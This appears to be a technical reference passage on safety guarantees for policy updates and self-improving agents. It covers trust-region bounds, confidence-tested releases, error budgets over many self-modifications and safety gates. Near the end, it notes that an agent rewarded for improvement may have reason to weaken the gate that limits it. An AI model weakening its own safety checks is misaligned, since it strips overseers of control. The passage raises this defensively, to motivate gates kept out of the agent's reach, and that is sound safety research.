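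The full algorithm estimates A from fresh trials, updates, and repeats until the estimated advantage is too small to distinguish from error. With an error level of 0.1, it stops after at most 7,200 updates. However, for four possible actions, Kakade and Langford's proof requires roughly a million trials before each update. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tried the algorithm on a grid of 16 squares. It needed more than 1,400 trials, the most their plots covered, to change the policy even once. They point out that Kakade and Langford meant the analysis to show how the method scales, not as a practical safety guarantee.

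The guarantee also concerns improvement, and a policy that can no longer improve may still be far from the best one. Kakade and Langford bound the remaining shortfall by a multiple of another likelihood ratio, which is how often the best policy visits a state divided by how often the current one does, at the state where this is largest. To keep this ratio small, they assume the agent can restart from a wide spread of states. A simulator allows this, but an agent in a hospital or a chemical plant may have no safe way to do it.

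### The trust-region bound and its dropped constant

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy. They estimate the new policy's performance as if it visited each state as often as the old one does. Calling this estimate L, they prove that

performance(π₁) ≥ L(π₁) − C × KL_max, where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

KL_max is the KL divergence in the state where the two policies differ most, and ε is now the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any single action. Performance here is the total discounted reward, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ) times the largest single reward. The proof pairs the two policies so that they choose the same action as often as possible. L correctly accounts for the first disagreement, so the error comes only from runs with two or more. That error is proportional to TV², which is at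 most the KL divergence.

At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, ε. Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses in the same setting, would only halve it. By the same inequality, a step with a KL divergence of κ can raise L by at most 100ε√(2κ), while the penalty is 39,600εκ. The penalty overtakes the largest possible gain at κ ≈ 0.000013 nats, so the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement from any larger step.

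Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their working algorithm replaces it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, set to 0.01 nats in their locomotion experiments. The algorithm limits the average KL divergence across states instead of the maximum, because constraining every state separately is impractical. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

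These changes remove the guarantee of improvement. At a KL_max of 0.01 nats, the theorem allows performance to fall below L by 396 times the largest advantage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total performance cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous once the largest advantage exceeds about 0.25. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* gives a worst-case bound for the limit on average KL, but the possible loss grows with the square root of the limit, so halving the limit reduces the loss by only 30%.

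For safety, the switch from maximum to average divergence may matter most, because emergencies are likely to be rare states, and a large policy change in a rare state adds little to the average. If the agent visits a state 0.1% of the time, the policy in that state alone can diverge by 10 nats before the average reaches 0.01. That is enough to make the old policy's usual action there 22,000 times less likely.

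The algorithm still learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, whereas a version with a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit never learned to hop or walk forward. Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum limit only on balancing a pole on a cart, where learning was somewhat slower than with the average limit. But these experiments measured reward, and a method can reliably raise average reward without preventing rare failures.

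Developers still cite the bound when they train language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from its total variation form, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the KL version holds with the two policies in either order. If each answer counts as a single action, the policy has no influence on which prompts come next, so L is exact and the penalty for unfamiliar states, with its large constant, is unnecessary. The remaining error comes from estimating L with a limited sample, which the theorem does not cover.

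*Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) raises the related objection that guarantees for cautious updates assume accurate value estimates for every state and action, which an agent using a neural network cannot have. Its method makes the value estimates cautious instead of the policy updates. In each round, the agent looks for the highest value estimates that satisfy a consistency condition with its current policy and are no lower than the previous ones. The policy can take large steps and temporarily get worse, but its true value never falls below the estimates. The neural-network version replaces the condition with a training penalty, so the proof no longer applies directly, but the estimates stayed below the true values in the paper's control experiments.

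### Testing a candidate before release

Thomas and colleagues use the recorded losses to check how a new policy would perform, whereas the rules so far limit the step without this check. The user chooses a minimum performance and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

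1. The algorithm sets aside one fifth of the records to search for a candidate, and keeps the rest for a safety test.
2. During the search, it predicts the result of the safety test for each policy. It then picks the policy with the best estimated performance among those it expects to pass.
3. It reweights the remaining records to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. If the bound is at or above the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no policy.

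This method uses the sample splitting from the last section, with a search designed to suit the test. A policy that moves too far has noisy weights and a low confidence bound, so the search tends to avoid it. When there are few records, the algorithm searches only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, as in Kakade and Langford, but it chooses the mixing proportion by cross-validation. If the proportion is one half and the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture must take that action between 20% and 70% of the time.

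Thomas and colleagues tried three ways to compute the lower bound. The rigorous method caps each reweighted return at a limit c and subtracts a margin that includes the term 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)), where n is the number of test records. With 800 records and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.011c. If the candidate's estimated performance is 0.04 above the minimum, the term alone exceeds that difference once c passes roughly 3.6. The other two methods, Student's t-test and the bootstrap (which resamples the records to estimate the error), need less data but can fail more often than the stated probability.

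Capping the weights is safe here because it makes the estimated performance too low, but with reweighted losses it would make the estimated risk too low. Missing coverage is also safe for rewards and dangerous for losses. An agent can keep both capping and missing coverage safe by recording one minus the loss and certifying a lower bound on that value.

In a standard test problem, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the rigorous bound first approved an improvement with 900 trials, or 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap version approved one with as few as 50. With 5,000 trials, all three versions found an optimal policy. They approved a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in this problem, where the allowed rate was 5%, and never in the grid or in an advertising problem built from a large company's data. The tests were therefore safe, but they also rejected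 many policies that would have been fine.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to machine learning in general, where the undesirable behavior might be unfair predictions or a dangerous insulin dose. These are the Seldonian algorithms mentioned in the last section. None of these methods fixes a step size in advance. The agent can move any distance if the records are good enough to show that the destination is acceptable.

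### Charging for an unreliable estimate

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, build the uncertainty into the quantity that the agent maximizes. For a fixed new policy and performance scaled between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true performance ≥ reweighted estimate − √((1−δ)K² / (δn)).

Metelli and colleagues call the last term a Rényi penalty because ln K² is the Rényi divergence of order 2. The penalty grows as the effective sample size, n/K², shrinks. They object that the trust-region limit has little statistical meaning, because it comes from a theorem about exact performance and so does not depend on how many records the agent has.

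The bound needs only a finite K², so it also holds when the ratio is unbounded. For example, the ratio is unbounded when a normally distributed policy widens its spread, so a cap on the ratio would rule out that step. However, the bound requires a large margin. At δ = 0.05, the penalty with 1,000 records is 0.14 even if the policy does not move, and reducing it to 0.05 takes an effective sample of 7,600. With 100,000 records, that means K² can be at most 13.

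In practice, users tune δ for performance. When Metelli and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, δ = 0.2 kept the policy too close to the old one to reach the optimum, and values near 1 let it move too far. The best result came at δ = 0.4, where the bound may fail 40% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the policy is chosen without looking at the records, but the agent uses those same records to search for the policy with the highest bound. For long tasks, Metelli and colleagues replace K² with an estimate, because the exact bound raises the worst single-step divergence to the power of the number of steps. The penalty is a sensible way to discourage large steps, but the resulting policy has no guarantee unless someone tests it on new data. On four control tasks with neural-network policies, the method scored between 1% and 8% worse than trust-region optimization.

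### When to stop and revalidate

Metelli and colleagues' agent alternates between optimizing on old records and collecting new ones, which raises the question of how far it should move before collecting again. The answer below is this reference's own calculation, using their formula for K² between two normal distributions.

Suppose a policy chooses a number, such as a temperature, from a normal distribution, and the agent wants to move the average by s standard deviations without changing the spread. If it does so in one step, K² is exp(s²). If it takes T equal stages and collects new records at each one, every stage has a K² of exp(s²/T²). Keeping the same effective sample size N throughout takes N × exp(s²/T²) records per stage, so the total is

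N × T × exp(s²/T²).

The table shows this for a move of four standard deviations.

| Stages T | Step, in standard deviations | K² per stage | Total records, as a multiple of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 109 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 5.9 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 17 |

One intermediate stop reduces the number of samples required by a factor of about 80,000. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives T = s√2, so the step size that requires the fewest samples is 1/√2, or about 0.7 standard deviations, regardless of the total distance. At that step size, K² is e^0.5, about 61% of each sample remains effective, and the KL divergence is 0.25 nats per stage. The total number of samples required is about 2.3s times N, which grows linearly with the distance, while the number required for a single step grows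 exponentially with the square of the distance.

The exact step size matters little, since steps of half a standard deviation or a full one require only 10% to 17% more records than the best step. If the agent needs only about exp(KL) records for a usable estimate, the best step is one standard deviation. Larger steps also make sense when each stop adds a lot of overhead. If that overhead is equivalent to collecting another 10N records, the four-standard-deviation move is most efficient in three stages.

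The pattern does not depend on the normal distribution. An agent can reach best-of-64 in one step, with a K² of 32, which takes 32N records. It can reach the same policy in three stages by deploying best-of-4, then twice deploying the best of four proposals from the policy it last deployed. Each stage has a K² of 2.3, so the three stages take 6.9N records in total.

In their hill-climbing problem, Thomas and colleagues got better performance by collecting trials in stages than in a single batch. With 200 trials in one batch, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they switched to each better policy as they approved it, performance was between 0.7 and 0.86, because the later records came from policies closer to the good ones. Their staged version reuses old test records, which breaks the independence that the proof needs. They accept this because the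 rigorous bound is so cautious. Each stage also has its own chance of approving a bad policy. The original paper bounded the total over k stages by 2δ, and Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

Staging works only if every intermediate policy is safe, because the agent has to deploy each one to collect the next records. Suppose either of two mutations alone destroys a protein's function, but the two together preserve it. A policy that moves gradually will propose many sequences with only one of the mutations, and the safety test should stop it. The agent would have to jump over the harmful region in one step, with the full exponential penalty, even though sequences with both mutations are safe.

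### Moving beyond the data by assuming smoothness

Reweighting provides no information about an action that no earlier policy took. *SafeOpt* (Sui et al., 2015) can classify such actions as safe by assuming that similar actions have similar results. It suits problems with a few adjustable settings, such as a robot's control parameters, where the agent must never try a setting whose performance is below a threshold h.

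The agent starts with at least one setting that it knows to be safe. It fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every setting a predicted performance and a confidence interval, which is narrower near settings it has tested. It also assumes a limit S on how fast performance can change with distance. The agent then treats a new setting as safe if some setting already in the safe set satisfies

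lower confidence bound − S × distance ≥ h.

The agent picks the settings in the safe set that might be the best or that might enlarge the set if measured. It tests the one it is most uncertain about and then updates the model. If the assumptions hold, then with high probability the agent never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting nearly as good as the best it can reach through safe settings.

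The step size here is the safety margin divided by the slope limit, S. If a setting has a lower bound of 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and S is 2, the agent can move up to 0.15 units from that setting. More data narrows the confidence interval and widens the margin but does not change S.

The usual objection is that nobody knows how smooth the function is. If the true maximum rate of change is 4, performance could fall below the threshold after 0.075 units, and half of the newly approved range could be unsafe. Measurements can show that S, the assumed maximum rate, is too low, but not that it is high enough, because performance may drop sharply between tested points. The confidence intervals need a similar assumption, an upper limit on a norm that measures how irregular the function is.

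Later work has replaced one assumption with another. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig removed the slope limit and relied on the Gaussian process's intervals alone, so the guarantee depends more on the choice of model. Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, objected that implementations typically set the intervals' width by rules of thumb that invalidate the guarantee, and that a limit on the norm is very hard to obtain in practice. Their method needs only a slope limit and a limit on the measurement noise, which engineers can sometimes derive from the physics of a machine. Tokmak and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the norm from data, but this requires assumptions about how well the data represent the function.

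Prinster and colleagues avoid the question only because their agent never leaves the safe policy's range. Which assumption is easier to accept depends on the problem. A motor's response to a small change in voltage may well have a known slope limit, but a protein's response to a mutation usually does not, because replacing one amino acid can destroy the protein's function. Even where the share of working variants falls gradually with distance, as it did for chorismate mutase, any particular variant may still be unsafe.

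## Proofs about cumulative risk over many self-modifications

A self-improving agent changes its policy many times, and each change brings its own chance of error. Suppose each round's test approves a bad change with probability 0.05. If the agent proposes 100 bad changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the tests may depend on one another, the general upper limit is the sum of the 100 probabilities, which is 5 and therefore vacuous. A guarantee for the whole run needs per-round probabilities with a small sum.

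### Dividing an error budget over the rounds

An agent that allows a total failure probability of δ = 0.05 can give round t the share

δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to 0.05 over an unlimited number of rounds. The table uses these shares in the exact worst-case calculation from earlier, for an agent that certifies a tolerance of 5% with 10,000 fresh records in each round.

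| Round | Share of the budget | Useful records needed | Relative to round 1 | Largest usable β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 68 | 1 | 147 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 158 | 2.3 | 63 |
| 100 | 3 in a million | 248 | 3.6 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion | 427 | 6.3 | 23 |

The share δₜ at round 100 is 10,000 times smaller than at round 1, but the test needs only 3.6 times as much data. The chance of a false approval falls exponentially with the number of useful records, so the number needed grows with ln(1/δₜ). An agent with a fixed supply of records per round therefore has to take gradually smaller steps.

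An agent that knows it will stop after 100 rounds can use equal shares of 0.0005 instead. Each round then needs 148 useful records, so the 100 rounds need 14,800, compared with about 21,000 for the falling shares.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds a self-improvement procedure around such a budget. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find when noisy tests are the only way to measure a system's performance, so Wu and colleagues use a statistical test instead.

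1. The agent proposes changes by any method it likes and may screen them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version, the score and the test.
3. It reserves a share δₖ of the budget for this confirmation test, the kth so far, before it sees any of the test data. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share.
4. It compares the candidate with the current version on fresh cases and adopts the candidate only if the test passes at level δₖ.
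5. It makes its next proposals from whichever version is now in place.

Proposals can depend on everything that happened earlier, including past test results, but not on the data for the coming test. The optimizer's curse therefore inflates the screening scores but not the confirmation result.

The theorem concerns candidates whose expected score is no higher than the current version's. Suppose that such a candidate in round k passes its test with probability at most δₖ, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and that the δₖ add up to at most δ. Then the probability that the agent ever adopts such a candidate is at most δ. The proof adds up the probabilities for the individual tests. It doesn't require the rounds to be independent, so each candidate can depend on which earlier ones passed.

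So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score never falls. If the score is one minus the loss, a policy that starts within the risk tolerance stays within it. This guarantee holds only if the score and the distribution of cases stay the same throughout.

The rule requires a strict improvement because small increases in risk can add up. If the agent could adopt any version whose risk is at most 0.001 higher than the current version's, 100 adoptions could raise the risk by 0.1. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this drift *bio-creep*.

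Fresh comparisons avoid the sums over orderings that multi-round reweighting requires, but someone has to run the candidate before approving it. Running it first is easy for an image classifier but may be unacceptable for an agent whose mistakes during the test cause real harm.

### What the budget costs in missed improvements

Wu and colleagues first tested the procedure on a program that computes integrals. The program's only setting is the number of intervals, which has seven options. Its score is the share of 36 integrals it computes accurately enough. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, with random proposals.

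| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with a bad adoption | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight cases | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate tests at 0.05 | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Tests that share a budget of 0.05 | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation clearly helped here, but sharing a budget was no better than testing each change at 0.05. When the integrals had to be more accurate, no rule made an error and all three reached the same score, but the shared budget took about three times as many comparisons as screening.

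In a second simulation, each proposal had a known positive, zero or negative effect. The shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with a bad adoption from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the avoided errors were adoptions of changes with no effect, so the budget prevented very little harm. It also made the agent miss real improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the agent adopted 0.32 beneficial changes per run, compared with 1.30 under separate tests.

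The main constraint was a limit of 512 observations per test. A change with a gain of 0.10 had a 29% chance of passing at level 0.05, but only a 5% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test. No test with 512 observations could have given that change more than a 15% chance of passing at the stricter level.

Wu and colleagues also give a sample size that is large enough for a simple test to miss a gain of μ with probability at most q:

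n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/δₖ) + √ln(1/q))².

With the 1/t² shares and q = 0.2, detecting a gain of 0.10 takes about 2,000 comparisons at round 1 and 4,700 at round 100. Detecting a gain of 0.01 takes 470,000 at round 100. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of rounds.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. They prove that certified gains add up over a run, and that the total probability of failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. But further gains can become harder to validate as an agent approaches the best possible score. If the current score is u below the maximum, the number of trial runs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/u in the worst case.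 In their test on data-science programming, 39% of 96 independently generated candidates appeared to meet the target when re-evaluated later, but only two had passed validation, which used 48 tasks.

Wu and colleagues ran their full procedure on a real training task only once, for two rounds. The agent adopted a candidate image classifier that beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 sampled images. It then rejected a second candidate, trained from the first, that scored 0.016 points lower than its parent. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two rounds are too few to show whether its long-run error rate is right.

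### A limit on gates that classify changes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. The gate is a classifier that uses some features of a proposed change to label it safe or unsafe. Let δₜ be the fraction of unsafe changes the classifier accepts in round t, and sₜ the fraction of safe changes it accepts. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₜ to be finite, so that total risk stays bounded, and the sum of the sₜ to be infinite, so that improvement never ends. For many risk budgets, no classifier can achieve both.

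The proof begins with the reweighting identity, applied to safe and unsafe changes instead of new and old policies.

1. Let v be the probability density of a feature value among safe changes divided by its density among unsafe ones. Then sₜ is the average, over unsafe changes, of v for those that the gate accepts and 0 for the rest.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, sₜ ≤ K√δₜ, where K² is now the average of v² over unsafe changes. Hölder's inequality extends this to sₜ ≤ Cδₜᵇ, where b = 1 − 1/a if the average of vᵃ is finite. The exponent b is always below 1.
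3. Suppose the budget follows a power law, δₜ = c/tᵖ with p above 1. Then sₜ is at most a constant divided by tᵖᵇ. If the average of vᵃ is finite for some a above p/(p−1), the agent can choose b so that pb exceeds 1, and the sum of the sₜ is finite.

A gate can accept fewer unsafe changes only by accepting a smaller set of feature values. Safe changes share the excluded values, so the gate also rejects most safe changes.

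For example, suppose the feature is normally distributed for both safe and unsafe changes, with means one standard deviation apart. Under the 1/t² budget of 0.05, the best possible gate accepts 19% of safe changes in round 1 and about one in 4,700 in round 100. Even if every proposal were safe, the expected number of changes accepted over an unlimited run would be only about 0.55.

Equal shares do better over a known number of rounds. Scrivens proves that with N rounds, a total budget B and means Δ standard deviations apart, the largest possible sum of the sₜ is

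N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a million rounds, B = 1 and Δ = 1, this gives about 87 accepted improvements. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. A budget of 1 allows one false acceptance on average if every proposal is unsafe, and reducing it to 0.05 lowers the limit to about 8. Doubling the separation to Δ = 2 raises it from 87 to nearly 3,000.

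The impossibility theorem has an exception for budgets that fall more slowly than any power law with p above 1, such as shares proportional to 1/(t ln²t). The sum of these shares is finite, but the sum of δₜᵇ is not, so the best classifier may satisfy both conditions. Scrivens regards power-law budgets as the ones that matter in practice, but *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a slower-falling budget for a software agent that edits its own instructions and limits. When both budgets total 0.05, the slower-falling shares are about twice as large as the 1/t² shares at round 100 and 2,500 times as large at round one million. The limit of 87 in a million rounds still applies, because it covers every way of dividing a total budget of 1.

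### Accepting only small changes to a verified system

Scrivens proposes a different gate that never accepts an unsafe change, provided its assumptions hold. It starts from a system verified as safe with a margin m, such as the closest a robot comes to an obstacle. As in SafeOpt, the permitted step is the margin divided by a limit on the rate of change, so the gate accepts any parameters within a distance r = m/L of the verified ones. Here L is the *Lipschitz constant* of the system's behavior with respect to its parameters.

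The gate, too, accepts or rejects changes based on one feature, their distance from the verified system. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe change lies closer than r, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there. The theorem is therefore more about features on which safe and unsafe changes overlap completely than about classifiers in general.

Scrivens tested the gate on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, while training 147,456 added parameters. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and the gate accepted about 35% of proposals. But the estimated L of 0.168 and the margin of 16.3 imply a radius of 97, and Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. Because the tested radius was 38 times smaller than the formula allows, the result is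 little evidence that L was right. Fifty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, and low perplexity is a weak test of safety.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compares the two kinds of gate on small neural networks that control simulated robots. All 18 classifiers either kept accepting unsafe changes or came to reject almost every change. The ball made no errors in validation tests on networks with up to 17,408 parameters, where Scrivens could prove a value for L. But it accepted no changes of the size used to test the classifiers. For a network with 240 parameters, changes had to be about 30 times smaller before it accepted half of them. The headline comparison of 500,000 accepted changes with 87 assumes an acceptance rate of one half, so it compares many tiny changes with fewer large ones.

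With staged revalidation, the agent can travel further by verifying its new position and drawing a new ball around it. On a simulated robot arm, the network moved 17 times further than the first radius in ten stages, with no detected errors. When Scrivens added obstacles, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in one run, and the steps shrank with it. In another of the five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, which can only happen if the estimated L was too low or the margin too high.

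For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens again had to estimate L. The gate let through 79% of 200 training steps without a new safety check, and the model passed all 42 checks on ten prompts. With a stricter set of 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and ended the run in an unsafe state. The ball only extends a safety check's result to nearby models, so it cannot catch harm that the check misses.

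### Whether each test can gather more evidence

Wu and colleagues seem to disagree with Scrivens about whether an agent can keep improving on a finite error budget. They differ on what happens to the separation Δ between good and bad changes. Scrivens holds Δ fixed because the features of a change contain limited information. But an agent that can test its candidates can increase Δ, because the separation between the average scores of a good and a bad candidate grows with the square root of the number of trials.

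To accept 80% of good changes under the 1/t² budget, a test needs a separation of about 2.7 at round 1 and 5.4 at round 100. Doubling the separation takes about four times as many trials. The agent can therefore keep accepting 80% of changes of a given size indefinitely if it can run a slowly growing number of trials per round.

Wu and colleagues prove a result like Scrivens's for tests that cannot grow. Suppose no test outcome is more than C times as likely under the actual candidate as under one that brings no improvement. A test that passes a useless candidate with probability δₖ then passes any candidate with probability at most Cδₖ, by the same argument as the ratio rule for risk. The expected number of adoptions over an unlimited run is therefore at most Cδ. For 512 observations that are each +1 or −1, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so this limit is too loose to matter in practice. Both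 papers show that improvement eventually stops when the evidence per decision is bounded, but their results differ in how soon that matters.

Scrivens's assumption fits a gate that evaluates a change from its parameters or a fixed set of measurements. For three simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09, so the features carried almost no information about safety. Wu and colleagues' assumption fits software that the agent can run repeatedly on new cases in a sandbox. A fixed benchmark lies between the two. Drawing more cases from it with replacement gives a more precise score on that benchmark but provides no more information about cases outside it.

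An agent is closer to the pessimistic case when harms are rare. To certify a harm rate below one in 10,000 at round 100, it needs about 127,000 harm-free trials. If it can't run the candidate and must reweight a fixed record, the record provides less evidence as the policy moves away from the recorded data, while the budget requires more evidence every round.

An edit can also shift the data that the agent encounters. Sengupta's gate subtracts an allowance for such shifts, but Sengupta states that the safety of the whole procedure is unproved when one occurs.

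### Limiting the models an agent can reach

An error budget limits how often the agent adopts a bad change, but self-modification can also affect whether the agent can learn from data at all. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this problem in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They ask when an agent that changes its own learning method keeps the standard guarantee of learning theory, which is that, with enough data, it will learn a model close to the best in its family for any distribution of the data.

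Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if the family of all models the agent could reach by modifying itself has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If the dimension is finite, measured error is close to true error for every model in the family at once. If it is infinite, the family can fit any labels on arbitrarily large data sets, so no sample size is enough for every distribution.

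In one example, an agent classifies numbers with a polynomial and raises its degree whenever that improves the fit. Each increase adds only 1 to the VC dimension, but with no maximum degree, the dimension grows without limit. Checking each family of models separately is not enough, because a family with a single model has a VC dimension of zero, yet an agent that can switch to any such family can reach every possible model.

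Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The agent adopts a change only if

- the error on held-out validation data falls by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any model in a fixed family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having;
- the new models all belong to that fixed family, whose VC dimension is at most a chosen cap.

The margin includes e twice because the old model's measured error may be too high and the new model's too low. If the gaps stay within e, each adopted change reduces the true error by at least τ. With τ = 0.01, an agent that starts with an error of 0.20 can therefore make at most 15 changes if the best model in its family has an error of 0.05.

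The failure probability does not grow with the number of changes, because e covers every model in the family from the start. An error budget, by contrast, allots part of the allowed failure probability to each test. With e, the agent can even reuse the same validation data in every round, if it fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at the data.

The improvement required up front is large. The gap e is of order √((D + ln(1/δ))/n) for a VC dimension of D and n validation cases. If the constant is 1, a dimension of 100 and 10,000 cases give e = 0.10, so the measured error must fall by more than 0.20. The formula of Wu and colleagues requires about 1,200 cases for an 80% chance of approving a gain of 0.20 at round 100, but the cases must be new every round. For a linear classifier with a million weights, bringing e down to 0.10 would take about 100 million cases. With much less data,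 the rule is vacuous for large models because no improvement could pass the first gate.

Both approaches also assume that the agent cannot alter the test. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for improvement may have reason to weaken the gate that limits it. They suggest making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring that every change to it preserve the same cap. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget used so far out of the agent's reach.

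## Simulations of the warning signs that weights have degenerated

An agent can use the limits on β, K² and the KL divergence only if it knows how large these quantities are. Often it has just the weights of its recorded actions, and must judge from them whether the new policy has moved too far. Statisticians have proposed several warning signs, and simulations show how well they work.

### Why the estimated variance looks small too early

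The usual check is to estimate the variance of the reweighted average from the same records:

v = (1/n²) Σ (wᵢℓᵢ)² − R̂²/n.

The user accepts the estimate if v is below some tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unsound. For any two policies, there is a sample size no larger than ε⁻² × 2^(1+1/ε³) at which v is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. That limit depends only on ε, but an accurate estimate can require arbitrarily many records. So if the policies are far enough apart, the test will probably accept a bad estimate.

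The proof relies on weights averaging 1, which means large weights can't be common at every scale. Among the ranges 1–2, 2–4, 4–8 and so on, at least one of the first 1/ε³ or so must contribute very little to the average. At a sample size matched to that range, the record probably contains no weight large enough to make v exceed ε.

For ε = 0.1 the limit is about 2 × 10³⁰³ records, so the theorem only shows a flaw in principle. In practice the test fails much sooner. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated the earlier example of 100 two-way choices, where the chance of a bold choice rises from 0.5 to 0.7. They set every loss to 1, so the correct answer was 1, and drew up to a million episodes. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even where the actual error was large.

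The binomial probabilities explain why. The table describes a typical record of each size, in which episodes with up to a certain number of bold choices appear about as often as expected and episodes with more do not appear.

| Records | Most bold choices in an episode | Average weight (should be 1) | Estimated standard error | Largest weight's share | Effective sample size by the usual formula |
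|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 33% | 7 |
| 50,000 | 70 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 14% | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 73 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 6% | 95 |

With 1,000 records, the estimate is 14 estimated standard errors away from the truth. The true standard error is about 53. Episodes with more than 65 bold choices make up 84% of episodes under the new policy but less than 0.1% under the old one, so the 1,000 records include none. The estimated standard error reflects only how much the observed weights vary and is about the same for 1,000 records as for a million.

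Real losses can make this worse. If the data contain no harmful episodes, as was likely with 3,700 records in the earlier example, the estimated risk and its estimated standard error are both zero.

Estimated safety margins can also fail too often under mild shifts. Pournaderi simulated calibration with 2,000 records after a normally distributed input had moved by one standard deviation, which gives a K² of only 2.7. A safety margin estimated by resampling the data should have failed 10% of the time, but it failed 13–14% of the time. A fixed margin based on the true variance failed about 10% of the time. The estimated margin tended to be smallest when the error was largest, with correlations of roughly −0.5 to −0.75. When the heaviest weights happened to fall on low scores, they made both the threshold and the variance estimate too low.

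### The average weight

The simulation also suggests checking whether the average weight is close to 1, as it should be for any pair of policies. The loss was always 1, so the estimate was just this average. Statisticians often can't use this check because they know the ratio only up to a constant, but an agent can if it can compute both policies exactly.

The shortfall is roughly the share of the new policy's behavior that the record doesn't cover, which is 84% in the first row of the table. An agent that divides by the sum of the weights loses this information, because the normalized weights always add up to 1.

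The check can't detect small gaps. In the one-in-a-million example, the average weight of a typical record is 0.99, and the missing 1% could contain all the harm. Ordinary noise would usually hide a gap that small. In the three-action world, for example, the average weight of 1,000 records has a standard error of 0.07.

### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose using the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights as a warning sign. They wanted a measure that was not itself a reweighted estimate, because such an estimate is likely to fail for the same reason as the variance. The ratio varies from sample to sample, so they average it over many simulated samples of size n and suggest accepting n if the average is below, say, 0.01. The calculation doesn't require losses, so an agent can do it with proposals from the old policy without carrying them out.

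The largest of n weights is near the level that about one in n of the old policy's actions exceeds. If n is far below exp(KL), the new policy's typical actions have weights above that level. The small part of the new policy's behavior that the data contain then has weights near the top of the observed range, so a few records carry much of the total weight.

In the 100-choice example, Chatterjee and Diaconis averaged the largest weight's share over 500 samples at each size. This average correctly showed that small samples were inadequate and was far more stable than the estimated standard deviation. They also tested it on a method for counting the paths across a 10-by-10 grid that never visit a point twice. The average share was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths, began to fall noticeably at around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000. The 0.01 threshold is strict, but the table suggests that it needs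 to be, since with a million records the largest weight's share is 6% and the estimate is still off by 0.22.

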